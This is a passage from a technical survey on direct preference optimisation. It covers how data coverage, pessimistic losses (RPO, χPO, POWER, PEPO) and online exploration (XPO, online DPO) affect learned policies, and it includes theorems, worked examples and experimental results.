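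This success depends on the reward being linear in the features. If y₃ were a terrible response with the same features, the comparisons and the training would be identical, and DPO would still give it a probability of 0.989. An explicit reward model with the same features would lead to the same mistake.

Song and colleagues simulated training with and without features shared across responses. In the first simulation, 16 features described 100 responses, and the data compared only 50 of them. DPO and online RLHF both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In the second, 500 responses shared no features, and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, regardless of quality. That increase depends on implementation details, because plain gradient descent would not produce it in a softmax policy that starts uniform and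 has a separate score for each response. For each comparison, gradient descent raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, which can only reduce the probability of uncovered responses.

### When displacement makes a model less safe

DPO can move a language model's probability from the preferred response to responses with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on a single prompt and one-token answers. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point in every setting. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

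A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the network represents the tokens Yes, No and Never by the numbers 1, −1 and −1.2, and a token's score is its number multiplied by an adjustable value s. The score of No exceeds that of Never by 0.2s, so training the model to prefer No over Never increases s. But a larger s lowers the scores of both No and Never and raises the score of Yes. Real networks use long vectors, and Razin and colleagues prove a corresponding result for them. Tokens gain most when their vectors align best with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When those two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of their shared meaning.

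In their safety experiment, they had each model generate two responses to every unsafe prompt and ranked refusals above harmful answers. The models already refused most of these prompts, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. A pair of refusals contains no harmful answer, so it gives no direct evidence against one.

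To find which pairs make preferred responses less likely during training, Razin and colleagues scored each pair's similarity using the network's internal representations of the two responses. Across subsets of a chat dataset, higher average similarity consistently went with a larger drop in the preferred responses' probability. Similarity in wording did not predict the drop. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

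Other mechanisms may contribute to displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar to the preferred one, and suggested that this could cause displacement when many pairs interact. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability towards the most likely response. This effect grows stronger during training as rejected responses become less likely.

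Displacement can persist once it starts. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. The proportion was 4.21% with the paper's alternative loss, SquaredPO, which strengthens the regularisation on a preferred response when its probability falls.

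Displacement does more harm when fewer good alternative responses exist. Razin and colleagues think it is often harmless in general instruction following, where many responses are acceptable. In mathematics and reasoning, few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on such tasks.

A model can lose abilities even when training keeps the preferred responses likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a form of DPO with an added supervised loss. The implicit reward of preferred responses stayed close to zero while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2, so training had largely suppressed displacement. The model still got worse at tasks that its preference training did not target.

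## Can a different loss protect against gaps in the data?

A loss can stop the policy from shifting toward unseen responses on weak evidence. Several newer losses do this by counting uncertainty against a response, an approach known as pessimism. However, no offline loss can determine how good an unseen response is.

### How pessimism removes the all-policy requirement

Suppose an algorithm estimates the average reward J(π) of every policy and returns π̂, the policy with the highest estimate Ĵ. For any comparison policy π,

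J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The gap is therefore at most the amount by which π is underestimated plus the amount by which π̂ is overestimated. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate favours policies whose estimates are too high, and π̂ could be any of them. Limiting its overestimate normally requires data that cover the whole policy class, which is why plain DPO needs all-policy coverage.

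A pessimistic method lowers each estimate until it is unlikely to exceed the true value. The overestimate of π̂ is then at most zero, and only the underestimate of π remains. This underestimate is small if the data cover π well, because the method then subtracts little, so the bound depends only on the coverage of π.

The same argument shows that if π_ref generated the data, the learned policy can be worse than π_ref by at most a small statistical error, even if the data cover every better policy badly. This follows from taking π = π_ref, whose L1 coefficient is then 1, the lowest possible value.

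In the three-response example, suppose A's reward is known to be 0, and a pessimistic method scores B and C at two standard errors below their estimated rewards. If the estimates equal the true rewards of 1 and 2, 500 pairs from π_ref give B a score of about 0.7 and C about 0.3, so B ranks first. With 4,000 pairs, the scores are 0.9 and 1.4, and C ranks first. A pessimistic method can therefore still come to prefer a rare good response, but it needs more data to do so.

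Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's cautious reward fitting works this way, but it relies on known linear features to calculate the uncertainty. Nobody can calculate a reliable standard error for every response of a language model, so direct methods need to build the caution into the loss.

### RPO: pessimism through a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a game between a policy and a reward function. For each policy, an adversary looks for the reward that makes the policy look worst while still fitting the comparisons. The learned policy solves

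max_π min_r { η · E[r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) }.

Here y comes from π, y₀ comes from a fixed baseline policy, L(r) is the usual reward-model loss, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The baseline is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

Solving this directly would mean finding a new adversarial reward for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues instead reverse the order, so that the adversary picks the reward first and the policy responds to it. The problem then simplifies in three steps:

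1. For a fixed reward r, the best policy is π_r = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, and the highest value of E[r] − β · KL is the average of β log Z(x).
2. The terms multiplied by η are now −r(x, y₀) + β log Z(x). Substituting r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z turns them into −β log(π_r(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)).
3. Since π_ref is fixed, only −β log π_r(y₀|x) affects training, and this is a supervised loss on the baseline's responses. The same substitution turns L(r) into the DPO loss.

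The resulting method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), minimises

DPO loss + ηβ · E[−log π_θ(y₀|x)].

In practice, y₀ is the preferred response in each comparison. Suppose the data contain only one comparison, in which B beats A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A zero probability, however it divides the rest between B and C. Adding the supervised term leaves one solution, which gives B all the probability. C is the better response in the running example, but the data don't show that.

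For the original game, Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall in true reward against π is, up to constants, at most

[(1 + e^R)² · (T² + 1) · √log(N/δ) + KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / √n.

R is the reward range and N measures the size of the reward class. The coefficient T compares the reward error under π with the root-mean-square error on the data. If π_ref supplies both the data and the baseline responses, T² is at most the L1 coefficient of π, so this is a single-policy guarantee.

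The guarantee applies to the practical loss only if reversing the order leaves the solution unchanged. Liu and colleagues prove that it does when the reward class is compact and satisfies a convexity condition. For any two rewards in the class and any weighting of them, the class must also contain a reward whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs for every policy. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because there may be no network of that size that computes the average of two others.

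Huang and colleagues showed that RPO can fail without the condition. In the simplest version of their example, π_ref assigns probability 1/2 to response a₀, 1/(2n) to each of a₁ and a₂, and the rest to a₃. The reward class contains two functions. Both assign rewards of 1/2 to a₀ and 0 to a₃, but one assigns 1 to a₁ and 0 to a₂, and the other does the reverse.

With n comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data. Both rewards then fit the data equally well, and the supervised term cannot distinguish them because their policies give every recorded response the same probability. RPO may therefore return the policy that favours the worthless response.

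The original game avoids this mistake because a policy has to do well under the worse of the two rewards, and a₀ earns 1/2 under both. When the adversary moves first, the policy only has to do well under one reward. A convex class would also contain the average of the two rewards, which assigns 1/2 to both a₁ and a₂, and the adversary would choose that average.

Experiments with RPO show a clear effect on displacement and a small one on quality. In two models with about 7 billion parameters, the preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO beat DPO by 56% to 44% for one model and 54% to 46% for the other, but with 150 prompts per model, the margin of error is about 8 points. On the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, RPO's length-controlled win rates were 23.3% and 15.5%, compared with 21.2% and 15.4% for DPO.

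### χPO: a penalty that matches the possible error

Huang and colleagues keep DPO's form but replace its KL penalty. To see why, let ε² be the average squared error of a fitted reward, measured on the gaps between pairs from π_ref. Under another policy π, each error counts π/π_ref times as much. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error in the gap between a response from π and one from π_ref is at most

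ε · √(C^π),

where C^π is the L1 coefficient. The χ² divergence of π from π_ref is (C^π − 1)/2, so it directly measures how much a reward error can grow when the policy changes. The KL divergence grows far too slowly for this purpose. For a policy that always gives a response with probability one in a million under π_ref, the KL divergence is only 13.8, while the possible error is 1,000ε.

Subtracting a penalty of βC^π from a policy's estimated reward makes the estimate pessimistic. The reward can still look too high by up to ε√(C^π) − βC^π, but this is at most ε²/(4β), however poorly the data cover the policy. The comparison policy's reward, however, can look too low by up to ε√(C^π) + βC^π. If C^π is the comparison policy's value, the sum of these two bounds is smallest at β = ε/(2√(C^π)), where it equals 2ε√(C^π).

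To build this penalty into a DPO-style loss, Huang and colleagues need a formula for the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. For a penalty of the form E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], setting the derivative to zero gives

r(x, y) = β f′(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The KL penalty, which produces DPO, has f(z) = z log z, where z = π/π_ref, with derivative log z + 1. The χ² penalty has f(z) = (z − 1)²/2, with derivative z − 1. With the χ² penalty alone, the formula can fail because the optimal policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero. Adding the two penalties fixes this because their combined derivative, z + log z, falls without limit as z approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability.

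The resulting method, χPO, replaces each log z in the DPO loss with z + log z and clips the implicit reward gap to between −2R_max and 2R_max. For large z, z + log z grows like z, so the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R_max/β, compared with e^(R_max/β) in DPO.

This caution lowers the average reward when the reward is accurate. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, χPO's optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.14, 0.81 and 0.05, for an average reward of 0.91. DPO's optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.58, and its average reward is 1.56. χPO needs a much smaller β to make C likely, and at β = 0.01 it gives C a probability of 0.94.

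### The guarantee and the choice of β

The theorem for χPO holds for all comparison policies π at once. With E = V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n), the shortfall in true reward is, up to constants, at most

E√(C^π) + βC^π + E²/β.

Choosing β to suit one comparison policy π gives a bound of E√(C^π), which is a single-policy rate of order √(C^π log|Π|/n). The factor e^(2R_max) arises because near-certain preferences give little information about reward gaps. It grows from 55 at R_max = 2 to about 22,000 at R_max = 5.

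The theorem assumes that π_ref generated the responses, that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty, and that no policy in the class has an implicit reward gap above V_max. The last assumption limits every policy's density ratio to roughly V_max/β. Huang and colleagues argue that this does not assume good coverage from the start, because the optimal policy meets the limit anyway and excluding other policies loses nothing. Imposing the same limit on DPO could exclude its optimal policy, whose density ratio can be near e^(R_max/β).

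Choosing β is harder because the ideal value depends on C^π, which nobody knows in advance. Setting β = E without that knowledge gives a bound of order E · C^π. For a policy with a coefficient of 34, matching the tuned bound would take 34 times as many comparisons. If the policy class comes from a class of bounded rewards, some value of β achieves the better rate for every comparison policy, but Huang and colleagues know of no way to find it from the data.

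In one case of their four-response example, a₁ and a₂ are missing from the data, and DPO and χPO both fit the same wrong reward, which assigns 1 to a₂. DPO gives a₂ a higher probability than the safe response a₀ once β falls below 1/(2 log n), or 0.072 when n is 1,000. At β = 0.05, DPO gives a₂ a probability of 0.96. With the new link and the same β, χPO gives a₂ only 0.005 and a₀ more than 0.99.

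DPO can avoid a₂ with a larger β, but the proof adds a second prompt where a₀ is only slightly better than the alternatives, and a large β leaves too much probability on them. For any β, DPO's error is at least of order 1/log n, while χPO with β proportional to 1/√n has an error of order 1/√n. Halving the error means squaring the number of comparisons for DPO and quadrupling it for χPO.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the argument depends on changing the probabilities of responses that never appear in the data, which gradient training might not do. The objection is fair for a model with a separate score for each response, but not for a neural network, where changing one response's score also changes others.

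Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summarisation. GPT-4o compared the Pythia model's summaries with those in the supervised dataset, and the win rates below are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
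| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the two methods perform indistinguishably, with standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. A poor choice of β or too much training does far less harm to χPO. But the comparison somewhat favours χPO, because the link function in these runs had two extra parameters, which the team tuned separately for different settings. The same β also keeps χPO closer to the reference policy, so equal values of β do not constrain the two methods equally.

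### When another model wrote the responses

If a model other than π_ref wrote the responses, χPO measures uncertainty against the wrong distribution. Barla, Nevali and colleagues tested this with three possible responses in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). The best response made up 93% of the data but had a probability of 0.00025 under π_ref.

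χPO treated this thoroughly tested response as uncertain and failed to choose it. A short calculation shows why. Moving all the probability to it gives a χ² divergence of about 2,000. Even at β = 0.001, the penalty is about 2, while the gain in reward is only 0.5.

The promise that training will not do much worse than π_ref also fails here, because the data may cover π_ref itself badly. Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two ways in which chance results can mislead training:

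- A poor response that annotators rarely saw wins by luck, and the policy moves towards it. However many comparisons there are, some three-response problem makes DPO, IPO, SimPO and χPO (with β up to 1/3) lose more than 0.15 in reward, with a probability of at least 10%.
- A good response that annotators rarely saw loses by luck, and training damages an initial policy that already favoured it. In a similar construction, these methods and RPO lose more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%.

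Their method, POWER, uses the same adversarial game as RPO but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, −Σ w(y)π(y) log π(y), which rewards spreading probability over many responses. With w(y) = 1/|y|, the inverse of the response's length, the loss is the average over the data of

−log σ(β[log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π_θ(y_l|x)/|y_l| + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|]) − ηβ log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w|.

POWER's loss has no reference policy and instead uses the supervised term to keep the policy near the data. It has a single-policy guarantee like RPO's, but with the KL term replaced by the logarithm of the product of the maximum response length and the vocabulary size. As with RPO, the guarantee for this single-step loss requires regularity conditions on the reward class.

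POWER solves the example with the lucky poor response but loses more than 0.2 in the example with the unlucky good one, so Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels. Each preference label starts at its recorded value and drifts during training towards the value at which its gradient would be zero. The policy learns the preference for common pairs before the label has drifted far, but for rare pairs the label drifts first and the policy stays near its starting point. Rashidinejad and Tian prove this for a simplified model with a separate score for each response.

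They compared the methods, including the combined POWER-DL, on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. These are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | HelpSteer2, others' responses | UltraFeedback, others' responses | HelpSteer2 prompts, own responses | UltraFeedback prompts, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| RPO (DPO plus supervised loss) | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
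| χPO | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

χPO was well behind DPO when the responses came from other sources and roughly level with it when the initial model had written them, as the theory predicts. The test is not clean, though, because the experiments with the model's own responses also started from a much stronger model. SimPO, which has no pessimistic term, beat POWER in one setting and nearly matched it in another, so length normalisation probably accounts for part of POWER's lead over DPO.

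### PEPO: agreement between several policies

Barla and colleagues avoid the question of where the data came from by estimating uncertainty from disagreement. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly more conservative DPO loss. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to

min over the L policies of π_ℓ(y|x) · e^(−ζ_ℓ(x)),

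where ζ_ℓ(x) puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale. A response therefore needs support from every policy.

Suppose PEPO splits 3,000 pairs from π_ref into three subsets, and the fitted rewards for C are 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6. At β = 0.25, the three policies give C probabilities of 0.11, 0.58 and 0.94, and the combined policy gives it about 0.11. Each policy learns from only a third of the data, so the number of subsets, L, should be no larger than pessimism requires.

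The guarantee covers the tabular case, in which the numbers of prompts |X| and responses |A| are finite and every response has its own parameter. With high probability, the shortfall in the KL-regularised objective is at most of order

√(C⋆ · e^(R_max) · |X| · |A|² / n),

ignoring logarithms. C⋆ is the L1 coefficient of the comparison policy, measured against whatever distribution produced the data. PEPO doesn't need to know that distribution, and it achieves the √C⋆ rate without a value of β tuned to C⋆. A second bound falls like 1/(βn), so it is better when β is large.

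The bound is of no practical use for a language model, because |A|² is about 6 × 10¹⁸ even for two-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000. Barla and colleagues say that obtaining a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes is an open problem when the data distribution is unknown.

The experiments used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mixture of models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates against the initial model at each method's best epoch were 76.1% for PEPO, 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for RPO. With Mistral 7B, they were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. DPO's win rate rose and then fell as training continued, while PEPO's levelled off once L was large enough.

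The tested version of PEPO differs from the one in the theorem. For three responses and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 19 policies, but the experiments used two to four. Sampling exactly from the combined policy means drawing responses from one policy and rejecting those to which the others assign low probability. This rejected so many responses that evaluating an 8-billion-parameter model took about 80 hours. For the main results, PEPO instead takes the minimum probability across policies at each token, which cut the time to 1.25 hours. The policies are small adapters on one shared model, so they need little extra memory, but PEPO doesn't produce a single model that engineers could train further.

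### Can ratings fill the gap?

Some datasets also record how much better the preferred response is. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add this rating gap g to the DPO loss in two ways. RDPO uses

−log σ(βh − (β/β₁)g),

where h is the difference in log-ratios from the DPO loss, so the policy must separate two responses further when their ratings differ more. A small β₁ means high trust in the ratings. ML-RDPO instead adds a squared error to the DPO loss:

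−log σ(βh) + (g − βh)²/(2V).

It assumes that rating gaps are normally distributed around the true reward gap with variance V, and it can use examples that have only a rating or only a preference.

Ratings help most where comparisons are least informative. When one response wins 99% of the time, for example, ratings can still show how much better it is. ML-RDPO's bound replaces a factor of e^(R_max) · R_max² with R_max² + V when that is smaller. At R_max = 5 and V = 1, this reduces the number of comparisons required by a factor of about 140, ignoring constants. RDPO's bound depends on either DPO's error or the error in the ratings, whichever is smaller, provided that β₁ reflects their ratio.

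Both bounds still require all-policy coverage. Accurate ratings reduce the reward error on the data, but the error can still grow when the policy moves away from that data. Viano and colleagues obtain versions that need only single-policy coverage by adding a χ² penalty, and for RDPO they also assume that the data come from π_ref. They found that the penalty could make training numerically unstable.

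RDPO was the best of the tested methods in three of six comparisons across three models and two chat benchmarks. Swapping the ratings of up to 30% of pairs lowered performance quickly at β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed it at β₁ = 1/10. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the examples had ratings. These tests used UltraFeedback, where the preferred response is the one GPT-4 rated highest. The preferences and ratings are therefore not independent sources of information, although ML-RDPO's derivation assumes they are.

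### Pessimism with a separate reward model

A separate reward model makes some of the theory easier. Huang and colleagues also analyse χ²-RLHF, which fits a reward model and then optimises a policy with a χ² penalty. Its bound has the same dependence on C^π as χPO's but replaces V_max with R_max, because engineers can clip an explicit reward directly. χ²-RLHF also limits how much a single extreme density ratio can add to the penalty. The policy stage adds an error that shrinks with more unlabelled prompts, which are easy to collect. The best β still depends on the unknown coverage of the comparison policy.

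In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) make the reward model itself pessimistic. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly uses it to pick the best of several sampled responses. It then lowers the scores of those responses relative to those of a reference policy's responses, while keeping the model accurate on the recorded comparisons. A response keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. They prove that best-of-n sampling with this reward competes with best-of-n sampling under any other reward, as long as the data cover the resulting policy.

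On Reddit summarisation, PET raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward with PPO and no KL penalty moved far from the data distribution, yet its summaries were generally as good as or better than those from DPO, RPO and χPO. In this experiment, a large KL divergence did not by itself indicate overoptimisation.

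## Does fresh feedback during training make up for a weak initial policy?

Online training can collect comparisons that the original dataset lacks. Annotators compare whatever the policy currently produces, so a response that was rare at first can become common in later data. Once good responses begin to appear, training needs far fewer comparisons than it would without fresh feedback. But if the policy never produces a good response, annotators never see one, and more rounds of feedback do not help unless the algorithm deliberately explores.

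### The online loop and its annotator

Online DPO repeats three steps: the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and the next policy is trained on all the comparisons so far with the DPO loss. The reference policy usually stays fixed. Iterative DPO uses the same loop but collects a large batch of pairs before each update.

Collecting human labels for every batch is slow and expensive, so the annotator is often a larger language model or a trained reward model. The theory assumes that this annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. Kim and colleagues point out that if it does not, the policy converges to the annotator's preferences instead. Using a reward model as the annotator also brings back a component that DPO was meant to remove, although the policy learns only from the reward model's choices, not its scores.

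### When the better response never appears

Xie and colleagues proved that this loop can fail for a very long time with just two possible responses. The better response has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 1/2. The reference policy gives the better one a probability of e^(−1/(8β)), which is tiny when β is small. For any β below about 0.087, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first

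½ · e^(1/(8β))

rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum on the KL-regularised objective.

The proof considers the case where both samples are the worse response. The annotator then compares a response with itself, so the DPO loss on that pair is log 2 for every policy and its gradient is zero. Online DPO can therefore stay at the reference policy and sample from it again. The probability that both samples are the worse response in every one of those rounds is about 37%.

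With one comparison per round, the bound is 6 rounds at β = 0.05, about 260 at β = 0.02, and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The difficulty depends on the size of the rewards relative to β, so a reward gap of 5 at β = 0.1 is as hard as the gap of 1/2 at β = 0.01.

Offline DPO and standard RLHF with PPO also fail in the same example. Sampling from the current policy is therefore not enough by itself. Xie and colleagues call this sampling passive exploration because it relies on the policy's own randomness to find anything new.

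### XPO: a term that favours untried responses

Their alternative, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), makes two changes to online DPO. Each comparison is between one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, and the next policy minimises

Σ DPO loss + α · Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where the sums run over all rounds so far, ỹ is the response from π_ref, and α sets the strength of exploration. The new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy typically gives, which moves probability to other responses as far as the comparisons allow. It is the supervised term from the pessimistic method RPO with its sign reversed.

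This term makes the policy optimistic, as DPO's formula for the reward shows when rearranged:

β log Z(x) = r(x, ỹ) − β log(π(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x)),

where β log Z(x) is the highest value of the regularised objective for that prompt. For a given true reward, a policy with a lower π(ỹ|x) therefore implies that a higher value is attainable. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO picks one that implies a high value. If the implication is correct, the policy is good. Otherwise the policy produces the responses it overrates, they lose comparisons, and the new data correct the mistake.

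In the two-response example, Xie and colleagues let the policy class contain only π_ref and the optimal policy. After a round in which only the worse response appeared, the DPO loss is the same for both policies. But π_ref gives that response a log-probability close to 0, while the optimal policy gives it about −3/(8β), so XPO switches to the optimal policy immediately. If the rare response had been bad, the next few comparisons would have shown it.

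### Coverability replaces coverage by the initial policy

Exploration is easy in that example because there is only one alternative to try. In general, the number of comparisons that XPO needs depends on the coverability coefficient,

C_cov = min over μ of max over π, x and y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

C_cov is the maximum density ratio over the policy class, measured against the sampling distribution μ that minimizes it instead of against π_ref. The algorithm does not need μ as an input. For a single prompt, C_cov equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability any policy in the class gives each one.

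In the three-response example with an unrestricted policy class, C_cov is 3, while the same ratio measured against π_ref is 100. In the two-response example, C_cov is at most 2, while the ratio against π_ref is close to e^(1/(8β)). A worse initial policy raises the ratio against π_ref but does not change C_cov.

The theorem for XPO assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that |log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V_max/β. With a suitable α, the best policy found in T rounds has suboptimality of at most order

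(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) / T),

ignoring a further logarithm. The number of comparisons therefore grows like C_cov · log|Π|/ε², with no factor of e^(1/β).

If the policy class is unrestricted, the coverability C_cov equals the number of possible responses, about 10²⁴⁹ for 53-token summaries, and XPO would have to try almost all of them. The guarantee is useful only when policies in the class are related, so that testing one response gives information about others. For linear problems with d features, a more general version of the theorem depends on d rather than on the number of responses.

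The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the XPO loss. The exploration term makes this loss non-convex even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks. The theorem therefore bounds how much data XPO needs, but doesn't show that the minimum can be computed efficiently.

Their experiment gave a small gain. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model as the annotator.

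| Benchmark | Before training | Iterative DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

The team warns that changing the random seed can move the chat scores by 3 to 4 points, so the chat gains could be noise. The tested method also differed from the one in the theorem. It drew both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues say can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, and it set α to zero in the last round.

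### Other ways to explore

Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), which appeared at almost the same time as XPO, starts from a reward model instead of a policy. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes both methods as choosing a reward that fits the comparisons well and under which the best policy would achieve a high value. Xie and colleagues report that VPO's guarantee covers only linear contextual bandits and, unlike their guarantee for XPO, depends exponentially on the regularisation parameter.

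Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, object that this shared form has no effect under a KL penalty, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt increases the bonus but doesn't change the policy.

The argument depends on the constant being free. If the rewards must instead average zero on responses from some calibration policy, the best attainable value is −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) on those responses. This value acts on the policy just as XPO's term does. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that VPO derives its bonus from a calibration policy of this kind. The objection therefore applies more to simplified versions of the method than to the method itself.

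These methods never estimate uncertainty directly. When the features are known, an algorithm can estimate it and request feedback on the least familiar responses. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, combines such a rule with an explicit reward model that is pessimistic about the current evidence. For linear rewards with d features, the method's regret (its total shortfall over K rounds) is of order κd√K, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is large when preferences can be nearly certain. No algorithm can do better than order d√K. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and extends this approach from the KL penalty to a wider family of penalties.

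### How one batch can improve the next

Deliberate exploration is often unnecessary if good responses are merely uncommon. In the three-response example, estimating the reward gap between B and C to within 0.1 takes about 36,000 pairs from π_ref. Suppose DPO first trains on 1,000 of these pairs at β = 0.25, which typically gives C a probability between 0.11 and 0.94. Reaching the same precision then takes about 2,600 pairs from the new policy if C's probability is 0.11, or about 4,500 if it is 0.94, because B is then the scarce response. Including the initial 1,000 pairs, the total is below 6,000 in both cases.

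Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle, and they prove a version of it for online DPO without an exploration term. They assume that:

- annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model
- each policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where φ gives d known features and the weights θ have length at most R
- this class contains the optimal policy, with weights θ⋆
- responses from the optimal policy vary in every feature direction, so the data can identify every weight.

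As in the offline lower bound, coverage is defined over features rather than single responses. Let C(r) be the largest coverage coefficient among policies whose weights are within distance r of θ⋆. Then C(0) = 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r).

The proof first shows that if the current weights are within r_k of θ⋆, training on a batch of n new pairs gives weights within r_(k+1) of θ⋆, where r_(k+1)² is proportional to C(r_k)/n. A smaller distance means better coverage in the next batch, which reduces the distance again. To see how fast this can be, we can set the constant of proportionality to 1, let C(r) = e^(2r), and start at a distance of 4 with batches of 1,000 pairs.

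| Batch | Coverage coefficient when sampled | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,981 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.033 |

Four batches of 1,000 comparisons reach an error of 0.033. Reaching the same error with data from the initial policy alone would take about 2.8 million comparisons. With batches of 100, however, the guarantee never takes effect, because the bound on the error after the first batch is 5.5, which is worse than the starting distance of 4.

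The actual theorem requires n to exceed the coverage coefficient C(R) times a factor that depends on the number of features and other constants. Offline learning needs at least order C(R)/ε² comparisons to estimate the weights to within ε. Online DPO needs about C(R) · log(R/ε) comparisons to overcome poor coverage, plus a term of order R²/ε², which comes from noise in the labels and is not multiplied by C(R).

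The proof also suggests how to divide a labelling budget. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how C(r) grows, the best schedule starts with a large batch, shrinks the next few, and ends with another large one. Early batches have to overcome poor coverage, and the last one determines the final precision.

Kim and colleagues also remove the dependence on the initial policy with a hybrid sampler. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed design, a distribution over prompts and responses chosen to make the feature weights easy to estimate. In the three-response example, with no shared features, the design gives A, B and C equal probability. After one round, data from the design make the policy accurate enough to cover the optimal policy well, and a second round brings it to the required precision. When ε is small enough, on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons per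 round are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

This result is hard to apply to a language model because constructing the design requires known features and an optimisation over all possible responses to each prompt. Most of the difficulty is then in computation rather than labelling.

To test general chat, the team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with a reward model as the annotator. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started at 32.0%. Three rounds of online DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes through a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%. On Reddit summarisation with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs, online DPO kept improving while offline DPO levelled off early and then got worse.

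These results agree with the theory but do not show that its mechanism explains them, because the experiments did not measure coverage or vary the batch size around a threshold. Fresh responses could also help for other reasons, such as reducing overfitting to a fixed set of pairs.

### The threshold can be exponentially large

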